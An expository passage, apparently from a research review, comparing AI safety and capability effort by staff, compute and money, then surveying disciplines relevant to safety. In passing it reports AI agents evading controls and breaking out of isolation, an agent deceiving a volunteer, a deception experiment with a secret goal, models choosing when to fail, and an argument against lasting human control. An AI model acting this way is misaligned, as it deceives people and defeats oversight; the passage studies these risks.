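Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the two sides depends on a few people. They found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few people have far more co-authors than everyone else, and has little to do with safety or ethics.

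The evidence better supports a modest separation. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But they connected even fewer pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%. With chains of up to seven links, the difference between safety–ethics pairs and same-side pairs was no longer statistically significant.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers may study some of the same problems even though they write few papers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of safety organisations and individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that had already occurred, and the safety papers more with preventing future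 harm from capable systems. Choosing papers from each group's own outlets probably exaggerated this contrast. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both groups worried about systems nobody can inspect, results nobody can reproduce, and weak rules for the companies that build AI.

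## How does the effort compare with capability work in people, money and computing power?

In the best-known comparison, capability researchers outnumber alignment researchers by about 300 to 1. The ratio comes from a 2023 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. He thought there were plausibly 100,000 capability researchers in the world and 300 alignment researchers, and he wanted some of the best capability researchers to switch to alignment.

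The figure of 300 safety researchers matches McAleese's count of technical safety staff for 2022, and Aschenbrenner called it plausible for a generous count. The figure of 100,000 machine learning researchers has much weaker support. Aschenbrenner noted that 30,000 people had attended ICML, one of the three leading machine learning conferences, in 2021, and judged that the whole field must have at least 100,000 researchers. He gave no calculation connecting the two numbers.

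Conference attendance is a poor guide to the number of researchers, because students, recruiters and curious engineers attend too. ICML took place online in 2021, so attending cost little. Aschenbrenner also treated everyone in AI research as a capability researcher, including someone who trains a program to spot diseased wheat or studies unfair loan decisions. He counted people, whereas McAleese counted full-time equivalents (FTEs). But many engineers at AI companies never go to academic conferences, so 100,000 could be too low.

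Aschenbrenner also compared staff numbers within OpenAI. The company had about 400 employees at the time, and about seven of them were on its scalable alignment team, which studied how to supervise systems more capable than people. That is about 56 other employees for each team member, a sixth of his worldwide ratio. The count of seven leaves out OpenAI's other safety staff, and Aschenbrenner pointed out that not all of the 400 were researchers.

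To get a better figure for the capability side, someone would have to go through the organisations that build general-purpose models one by one, as McAleese did for safety. But most of the people concerned work at companies that don't publish what their staff do. A rough way to update the 100,000 is to assume that the number of researchers has grown as fast as the number of papers at the three leading conferences, which rose from 4,674 in 2021 to 12,249 in 2025:

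100,000 × 12,249 ÷ 4,674 ≈ 262,000

This probably overstates the growth, because researchers may now write more papers each. McAleese's 2025 figure of 604 technical FTEs gives a ratio of 166 to 1 if there are still 100,000 researchers, and 434 to 1 if there are 262,000. It is therefore unclear whether the ratio has risen or fallen since 2023.

### Other ways to work the ratio

Other counts of people and papers give much lower ratios. In each row of the table, the ratio is everything else divided by safety.

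| What is compared | Safety | Everything else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's figures, 2023 | 300 researchers | 100,000 researchers | 333 to 1 |
| McAleese's 2025 headcount, with Aschenbrenner's 100,000 | 604 FTEs | 100,000 researchers | 166 to 1 |
| The same headcount, with the updated estimate | 604 FTEs | 262,000 researchers | 434 to 1 |
| Employees of four frontier labs, 2026 | 373 people | About 10,600 people | 28 to 1 |
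| All AI articles, ETO's first two editions | 2% | 98% | 49 to 1 |
| All AI articles, ETO's current figures | 3% | 97% | 32 to 1 |
| Papers at three leading conferences, 2026 | 8.3% | 91.7% | 11 to 1 |
| Papers at ten conferences, 2025, with ethics added to safety | 12.4% | 87.6% | 7 to 1 |

The 28 to 1 ratio comes from a count by Glass.ai for the columnist Parmy Olson. It compares safety staff with all the labs' other employees, including lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. If half of those other employees did no research, a figure invented for illustration, the ratio of capability researchers to safety staff would be 14 to 1. The labs also say that the count of 373 safety staff is too low. If they are right, the ratio would be lower still.

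The ratios for papers don't measure people's time, and ETO's ratios compare safety papers with papers on every use of AI in every discipline. Even at the three leading conferences, the 91.7% includes papers on fairness and reliability that aren't meant to make models more capable.

The ratio also varies by country. In ETO's current figures, it is 21 to 1 for articles with an American author and 67 to 1 for articles with a Chinese author.

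These figures measure different things and are not interchangeable. The first three rows show how rare it is for an AI researcher to work full time on the risk of human extinction, though the estimate of 100,000 is weak. The 28 to 1 ratio is more useful for judging how the companies that build the most capable models divide their staff. The conference ratio shows how much attention safety gets in mainstream machine learning.

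The number of people on a project is also a poor guide to what they achieve. Olson writes in Mint that Google DeepMind, which has a workforce of about 4,000, had a core team of about a dozen for most of its work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. She also reports that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84-page document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. She sees these examples as signs that companies put few people on the projects they advertise most. But the protein work shows that a very small team can solve a hard problem.

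### Is the gap growing?

McAleese estimated that the number of full-time-equivalent staff in technical safety grows by 21% a year. A reader of his 2025 count replied that capability research was probably growing by 30–40% a year. The reader quoted figures showing that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years.

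Doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year. If the other changes took four years, tripling means 32% a year and a tenfold rise means 78%. The reader's estimate therefore fits the growth of the papers and the slower-growing companies, but not that of OpenAI. Company staff numbers also include sales and support staff, and companies that have become famous have usually grown faster than their field. The safety figure is uncertain too, since comparing McAleese's two headcounts directly gives 26%.

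If both estimates were right, the gap would widen quickly. Starting from 166 to 1, with 35% growth for capability research and 21% for safety:

Ratio after *t* years = 166 × (1.35 ÷ 1.21)^*t*

After five years, this gives about 287 to 1. With 26% growth for safety, it gives about 234 to 1.

Conference papers show the opposite trend. The three leading conferences had 65 other papers for each safety paper in 2023 and 11 in 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, the total number of papers grew by 36% a year, in line with the reader's estimate for capability research, while the number of safety papers grew by 171% a year.

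Both trends could be real, because McAleese's method misses most of the researchers behind the new safety papers, and many of them may not work on safety full time.

Staff numbers are also becoming a worse measure of research effort, because AI systems do part of the research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26% of the company's measured research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a brief request while people supervise. By August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on the company's busiest internal platform.

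In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic removed a good deal from the published report. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, and said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

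If AI agents do a growing share of both safety and capability work, the ratio of people will matter less than how companies divide the agents' computing power between the two.

### Computing power

AI developers use large numbers of specialised chips to train models, run experiments and respond to customers. They call this computing power "compute". A safety team without enough compute can't repeat an experiment on a large model, however many researchers it has.

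The best-known promise of compute for safety research came in July 2023, when OpenAI launched its Superalignment team. Mint describes it as a promise to use 20% of the company's computing power on safety research, but OpenAI promised only 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. That amount becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as it buys more chips. If OpenAI had secured 100 units when it made the promise, the 20 units it promised would be only 2% of its compute once it had secured 1,000.

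OpenAI apparently never gave the team even the limited resources it had promised. Lazzaro (2024) reports this in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, citing earlier reporting by her Fortune colleague Jeremy Kahn. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic to do very similar work. Lazzaro gives no figure for how much compute the team received, so it isn't possible to say how far short OpenAI fell.

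More than two years passed before a frontier lab published a comparable measurement. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs regularly report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, during one week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and about 16 times as much went to other AI research.

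Anthropic called the 6% figure conservative because the company counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. According to Business Today, the company also noted that some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on compute. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour may use almost no compute. The figure could therefore understate safety's share of Anthropic's whole research effort.

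News reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni writes that safety's share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself, which would mean that Anthropic's agents devote about twice as large a share of compute to safety as the company's research does overall. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research made up 12% of all the research compute. If EconoTimes is right, the 12% doesn't measure safety work at all, so only the 6% figure is safe to use.

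Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable with the 20% OpenAI once promised. OpenAI's figure was a share of all its compute at one date, while Anthropic's is a share of research compute only, which excludes what it uses to serve customers. If, hypothetically, research used half of Anthropic's compute, safety research would use 3% of the total. Anthropic's figure also covers only 13–20 July 2026, and a single large training run could change the share from one week to the next. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

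Despite these limits, compute is easier to verify than headcounts, because an inspector can count chips and measure the electricity they use without having to judge what each employee works on. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But the same chips can run safety experiments and train better products, so checking safety's share would require access to records of each job as well as to the building.

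Safety also uses compute outside research. In August 2026 OpenAI strengthened its monitoring of its own models after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the company's estimate that monitoring would take about 20 units of compute for every 100 that the models use, or a sixth of the combined total. This may prevent harm sooner than a research project would, but it is an ongoing operation rather than research. The similarity to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 is a coincidence, and the monitoring doesn't fulfill that promise.

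Even good figures from every frontier lab would leave out much of the world's compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The share of compute that one company uses for safety research can't be applied to the rest of the world's compute, much of which belongs to businesses that do no safety research.

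### Money

Philanthropy pays for much of the safety research outside companies. In October 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an estimate that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety. Its author expects the total to pass $1 billion in 2027, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public and some of the people this makes rich will probably donate to the field.

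Dividing the spending estimate by McAleese's 1,100 FTEs gives $227,000 to $545,000 per FTE. But philanthropists don't pay for all of those people. About 135 work for the British, European and American government bodies in McAleese's count, and 105 work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Excluding these 240 raises the range to $290,000 to $700,000 per FTE. The remaining employers also have to pay for offices, compute, fellowships and events, so the lower end is believable. The upper end is high for small non-profit organisations, which suggests that the headcount is too low, the spending estimate is too high, or much of the money goes to academics whom McAleese didn't count.

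Companies may spend as much on safety as philanthropists do. They don't publish their safety budgets, but staff numbers allow a rough guess. If each of the 373 people whom Glass.ai identified cost $1 million a year, an assumed but plausible figure for this industry, the total would be $373 million a year. Lazzaro reported in 2024 that some experienced AI researchers and engineers received pay packages of up to $10 million. Because companies pay so much, a given sum buys less research there than at a university.

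Capability work attracts much larger sums, even for new companies without products. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report by The Economist on "neolabs", independent laboratories founded by leading researchers who left big technology companies. In two years, 29 neolabs raised a combined $23 billion, though fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. That is $11.5 billion a year, or 19 to 46 times what ChinaTalk estimates Western philanthropists give to AI safety.

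This comparison leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other large developers, so it greatly understates the money behind capability research. It also compares money invested in neolabs for profit with donations, so the two sums reflect how differently people value the work as well as how much of it takes place. Neolabs also spend part of their money on computers that last for years, while most safety grants pay for salaries.

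The biggest difficulty is classifying Safe Superintelligence, which received about $8 billion of the $23 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the other leader of the Superalignment team, founded it after he left OpenAI. The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses people at a broad range of tasks. Counted as safety spending, its funds equal between 13 and 32 years of Western philanthropy at ChinaTalk's estimated rate. But the money could also count as capability spending, since it pays for one of the most ambitious attempts to build the kind of system that worries safety researchers. The company intends to advance safety and capability together while keeping safety ahead, so its accounts might not separate the two either.

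### Funding in China

The philanthropic money in ChinaTalk's estimate is Western. ChinaTalk argues that China's independent safety organisations have almost no money, and that this holds back the field there more than any lack of concern about the risks. Its author knew talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time, but there were few jobs for them outside poorly funded doctoral programmes.

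The largest Western funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), depends on a few wealthy individuals who chose the cause themselves. Individuals give much less to charity in China. Chinese charities received $21 billion in 2023, 77% of it from companies, while American charities received $557 billion, about 27 times as much, with 67% coming from individuals. The gap in billionaire wealth is much smaller. The United States has 989 billionaires with a combined $8.4 trillion, almost four times the $2.2 trillion held by China's 539.

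ChinaTalk traces the difference largely to two laws from 2016. The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. It encourages gifts to causes that the state recognises, and most donations go to fields such as health and education. A separate law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities, so a Western donor can't simply fund safety research in China. According to Shawn Shieh, a researcher whom ChinaTalk cites, many Chinese non-profits went within a few years from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home.

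The state has taken on most of the work instead. The largest institutions include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a think tank under the industry ministry, and none of them works mainly on safety. The Shanghai laboratory comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese research on the safety of frontier models. But it also develops its own family of language models, so it has to divide its money and staff between them and safety. In February 2025 China launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, as a network of people who already worked elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own. Some companies have also tried to sell safety as a service.

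According to ChinaTalk, state funding can't fully replace independent organisations, because they can pursue an idea before any official considers it important. AI safety was such an idea in the West for years. The argument is convincing for groups like METR, whose value depends on being independent of both the government and the companies they investigate. It is weaker for research papers, because the number of Chinese safety articles has grown rapidly, so universities and state laboratories can evidently expand the field without much help from philanthropists. A shortage of charitable money is therefore at most part of the reason safety makes up a small share of Chinese AI research.

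### Work that counts on both sides

Shanghai AI Laboratory, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic each do both safety and capability research. A single technique, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, can also contribute to both.

Anthropic has long argued that safety and capability work unavoidably overlap. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) reports the company's belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as doing theory. In one project the article describes, Evan Hubinger planned to give a version of Claude a public goal and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then test whether standard training removed the deception. The experiment required a model advanced enough to keep a secret.

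This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to advanced models, but a weaker one for building them, because a company could describe every larger model as preparation for the next safety experiment. Its competitors might respond by speeding up.

The ratio of capability to safety work depends on how projects that serve both purposes are counted. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of compute, with 6 for safety alone, 10 for projects that serve both purposes equally, and 84 for capability alone. Under Anthropic's conservative rule, the shared projects count as capability work, and the ratio is 94 to 6, or about 16 to 1. Counting them as safety work gives 84 to 16, or about 5 to 1. Dividing them equally gives 89 to 11, or about 8 to 1.

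In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate safety from capability by measurement. Most of them worked at or with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. They asked whether benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure safety or just general ability. If a model scores better on a "safety" test merely because it is larger, a company can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

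They began by giving each model a single score for general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put all the tests on a common scale. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of the 12 results on which the models differed most:

Capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

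Here each *z* is a model's standardised result on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

The team then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

Correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

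In this formula, *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. If the second list is the reverse of the first, the correlation is −100%.

The table gives some of the results. The team arranged every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

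| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Expert questions used in research on supervising advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
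| Resisting people's attempts to get round its refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four benchmarks in the table are as closely tied to general ability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded the same about around half the safety benchmarks they examined. More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks in the table because they flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

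Two benchmarks can sound alike and give opposite results. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence *c* in its answer and is right a fraction *p* of the time, one form of the score is:

Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, while the second shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. Suppose one model says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another says it is 100% sure and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident but gets a better, lower score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. In the experiments, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with language models' accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure using only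 the first part.

Ren and colleagues give three reasons why capability work comes to count as safety research: people assume that anything a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. As an example of misuse, they say that Google DeepMind reported results on one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had included that part only for comparison and its correlation with capability was 76.8%. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

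A property can still be important when the correlation is high. A medical chatbot that believes fewer falsehoods will harm fewer patients, whatever made it more accurate. Ren and colleagues reply that larger models will improve such properties anyway, so safety researchers should choose problems that will remain or get worse. This is sensible advice for choosing a research topic, but it helps less with the smaller, cheaper models that many people will go on using, which may keep the old weaknesses for years.

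A benchmark can also help compare two versions of the same model, because the model's size stays the same. Ren and colleagues considered this defence but thought it too weak in practice. They note that researchers studying damaged images once used measures that adjusted for general ability, but later work drifted back to measures that did not.

The correlations can change. The paper suggests that some tests of resistance to misleading inputs may have measured something distinct in earlier models before becoming almost indistinguishable from tests of general ability. The language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and several came from the same families, so the figures may not hold for current systems. The paper's advice to measure each property separately still fits the later finding that a model's size doesn't predict how far misbehaviour spreads after fine-tuning.

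In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks rather than papers, and they left out areas without well-established benchmarks. One of these was research on how models work internally, the largest subject among the 999 safety papers from the leading conferences in 2026. The results therefore don't show that half of AI safety research is really capability research. If half of those 999 papers were counted as capability research, the ratio of capability to safety papers at those conferences would rise from 11 to 1 to 23 to 1.

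## Which disciplines does the research need?

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to measure. Psychologists call this a lack of validity, and a test can have this flaw even if its scores are consistent. For example, an intelligence test written in English mostly measures knowledge of English if the child taking it speaks only Polish. Psychologists have spent decades learning how to detect this flaw, while most AI researchers learn to build systems rather than design tests of behaviour.

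Older disciplines also have methods for answering questions in other parts of AI safety. Yampolskiy named twelve relevant fields in his article for The Conversation. Five are branches of computer security. The others are computer science, machine learning, mathematics, decision theory, ethics, psychology and formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. He estimated, without giving a source, that about 100 people were working full time on the failures of multi-skilled AI systems and that only about a dozen of them had formal training in these fields. Many of the rest had presumably studied computer science, so he may have meant training in several of the fields. His list reflects his background in computer security and omits biology, economics, law and safety engineering.

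### What training produces and what researchers can prove

Machine learning researchers study how behaviour arises in training. Experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, but developers mostly discover such changes by testing the finished model. One reason is that many different parameter settings can produce the same score. For example, customers might give equal ratings to a help-desk model that solves their problems and one that has learned to sound as if it does. Which version the company gets can depend on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training.

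Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are working on an optimiser that draws on physics. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the optimiser's behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome of training easier to predict. They will also test whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions. Even if it can, researchers will still have to work out which solutions are aligned.

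Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists study what anyone can prove about an AI system. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for guarantees, or proofs of impossibility, for methods in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* asks what information a model's answers can hide and when a tester could discover a backdoor. A proof that no tester could find a certain kind of backdoor would be bad news, but it would stop companies from relying on a search that can't succeed.

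The institute's research agenda, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, points out a weakness in ordinary guarantees. Learning theory usually treats a model's remaining errors as random, but an advanced model might control when it fails. Suppose a proof shows that a model fails in at most 1 in 10,000 jobs. The model does a million jobs a year, and a failure would be dangerous in 100 of them. If the failures fall at random, the expected number of dangerous ones is:

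100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 a year, or one a century

A model that chose its moments could fail on every dangerous job without breaking the guarantee, because the guarantee allows this many failures:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 a year

AISI wants theorists to find guarantees that also hold in the second case. It expects a proof to be only one part of the argument that a system is safe, alongside tests of the system's behaviour and internal activity.

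### Attackers

Computer security specialists are used to opponents who choose when to attack, and they ask what an adversary could do. Yampolskiy applied this question to AI systems themselves. He proposed containing a potentially dangerous system much as people control self-replicating computer viruses. The attack on Hugging Face showed how hard containment is in practice, since the agents that carried it out were supposed to be working in isolation.

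Researchers don't know how much of alignment is a security problem. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, described two extreme possibilities in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", a capable system finds and exploits any gap between what its developers specified and what they meant, so a single gap can be fatal. In "Basinland", a model that is already close to good behaviour tends to move closer with further training, so several imperfect methods could add up to a good one.

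Irving did not claim to know which is closer to the truth, and said it may depend on how companies train and use AI. The answer affects which experts the field needs most. A security specialist facing an intelligent attacker is right to reject a defence that works 95% of the time, but an engineer in Basinland might combine that defence with three others.

### A hazard analysis, step by step

Safety engineers study accidents in whole systems, including the people and organisations that run them. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that an accident can happen even when every part works as intended, because nothing keeps the parts' combined behaviour within safe limits. Analysts use her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for gaps in control as well as broken parts.

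In a hypothetical example, an AI agent removes duplicate patient records from a clinic's database. An engineer approves each batch of deletions, and a manager decides how much time the engineer has for these approvals.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death after a doctor gives the wrong drug. They then name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the clinic no longer has a patient's allergy list. To prevent it, the analysts set a rule for the whole system that nobody may delete a record unless a complete copy exists.

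Next they draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The manager sets the engineer's workload, the engineer approves the agent's requests, and the agent sends commands to the database. Information travels back from the database to the agent, from the agent to the engineer, and from the engineer to the manager.

In the third step, the analysts go through every instruction in the drawing and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to check. For the agent's command to delete a record, the answers might be:

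| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | An outdated duplicate stays in the database, and a doctor reads that one. |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | Two patients share a name, and the agent deletes one of them as a duplicate. |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the record before the backup has finished. |
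| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent stops halfway through a merge, after deleting the old allergy list but before adding it to the new record. |

In the last step, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. The agent might delete a record too early because the backup program reports "started" and the agent reads this as "finished". The engineer might approve the deletion because the approval screen doesn't show the state of the backup, or because the manager allows 20 seconds for each batch. No component is broken in any of these cases. The analysts could recommend that the database refuse a deletion until it has checked the copy, so that safety no longer depends on the agent interpreting the backup's status correctly.

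Anthropic's break-ins fit this way of thinking because they began with a misunderstanding about internet access. An analyst who traced the flow of information might have asked how anyone would know that the network was sealed.

STPA has limits with general-purpose agents. An analyst can list everything a drug pump does, but would probably not have listed "publishes a malicious package in a public software library" among the actions of a model taking a test. Starting from a hazard such as "the model can reach computers outside the test" helps, because it covers that action and many others. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely an accident is. And the agents at OpenAI looked for ways around their controls, which a pump doesn't do, so safety engineers would need to work with security specialists.

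### Evidence from laboratories and from people

Biologists and chemists can find out whether a model's help works in practice. A chemist may see that a convincing written procedure would fail at its first step. To test whether AI helped beginners, Hong and colleagues needed a stocked laboratory and staff who could judge the samples.

Psychologists and cognitive scientists study the people AI training depends on. Developers often train a model on people's judgements of its answers, and AISI's *Cognitive Science* warns that limited attention, biases and moral blind spots can introduce systematic error. Using many judges tends to cancel out random mistakes but not shared ones. For example, if most judges prefer a confident answer to a correct one, adding more judges will only train the model more reliably to sound confident.

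Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed experiments on this problem when both worked at OpenAI. They focused on a training method called debate, a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on a hypothesis about people, that the best way to convince the judge is to be honest.

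AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate, so Irving and Askell suggested using people in all three roles. In one game they tried, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. One debater lies about which animal it is. They argue by drawing rectangles on the image, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that can't be false. The honest player can force the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas until one pixel can show who is right. In informal play, the honest player usually won.

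But the result might not carry over to AI. A judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for someone inventing one. An AI system might lie as quickly as it told the truth. Irving and Askell wanted experienced experimenters partly for their skill at finding such flaws in a design.

They also tried debates between experts about theoretical computer science, with judges from outside the field. In the first debate, even the judge who was present believed the liar, because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest expert didn't notice. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest expert. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but they suggest that the rules of a debate can matter as much as the judge's intelligence.

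Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it, so that it helps good judges and makes bad ones worse. Majority voting has a similar property. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 35% with three judges and 25% with eleven. Researchers therefore need to know whether people judge correctly more than half the time, and whether training can bring them above half if they don't. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals.

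In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, untrained participants could barely tell when an AI system was making things up. This is discouraging, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the participants had no second debater to expose the false claims. The experiments also show that models can now argue well enough to take the debaters' places.

### Incentives, values and law

Economists study how rules and incentives change behaviour. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues have a grant from AISI to apply this to AI systems. Part of their project concerns memory, because it is easier to make an AI system forget than a person. For example, if an AI agent that sells hotel rooms remembers the highest price a guest has ever accepted, guests have a reason to hide what they would pay. An agent that provably forgets might get more honest answers.

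Game theory often assumes that players have unlimited power to calculate. AISI asks whether behavioural economics, which studies how people really decide, would lead to different predictions about powerful AI. One reason to ask is that the agents at OpenAI spent days trying to defeat a check that nobody ran. A prediction based only on the true rewards would have been wrong about their behaviour.

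Philosophers ask what it means for a system to have a goal or an intention, and whose values it should follow. Irving and Askell address the last question using the idea of reflective equilibrium. They define an aligned answer as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and an awareness of their own biases. This explains how someone can be wrong about what they want. They admit that the definition may break down for real people, whose moral judgements come from a mixture of reasoning, intuition and emotion. They also expect some disagreements to survive any amount of reflection, and recommend that an AI system facing one should choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait. They note that waiting is not always possible, for example when a car's brakes have failed.

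A reader of Lau's write-up objected to the goal of lasting control over advanced AI. Parents don't raise a child to obey them forever, the reader argued, and people should likewise aim for a good relationship with advanced AI. More experiments can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the experiments should try to achieve.

Lawyers and political scientists study who has a duty to prevent harm and whether anyone can enforce it. When an agent in AISI's test deceived a volunteer programmer, either AISI or the company that built the model could have been responsible, and a court would need a reason to choose between them. Legal research can also explain facts that other methods only record. For example, ChinaTalk traced the lack of money for independent safety organisations in China largely to two laws.

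### Calls for wider participation

In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", Irving and Askell wanted AI safety organisations to recruit from experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, and from neighbouring fields such as neuroscience and law. They also announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists. They thought a large training effort might eventually need tens of thousands of people to make tens of millions of short judgements, and many researchers to get reliable information from them. The paper's title is broader than its proposal, because the experiments it describes would suit a psychologist who is good at statistics better than most political scientists or lawyers.

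In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the field's definition of AI safety is too narrow. They say that treating AI safety as the prevention of human extinction discourages researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt the extinction scenarios a reason to resist safety measures. They see AI safety as a continuation of the work that made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safer.

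To support this, they searched two databases for peer-reviewed research and followed the references of 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidate papers and kept 383. The largest group of these dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as wrongly labelled training examples. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including systems that resist correction.

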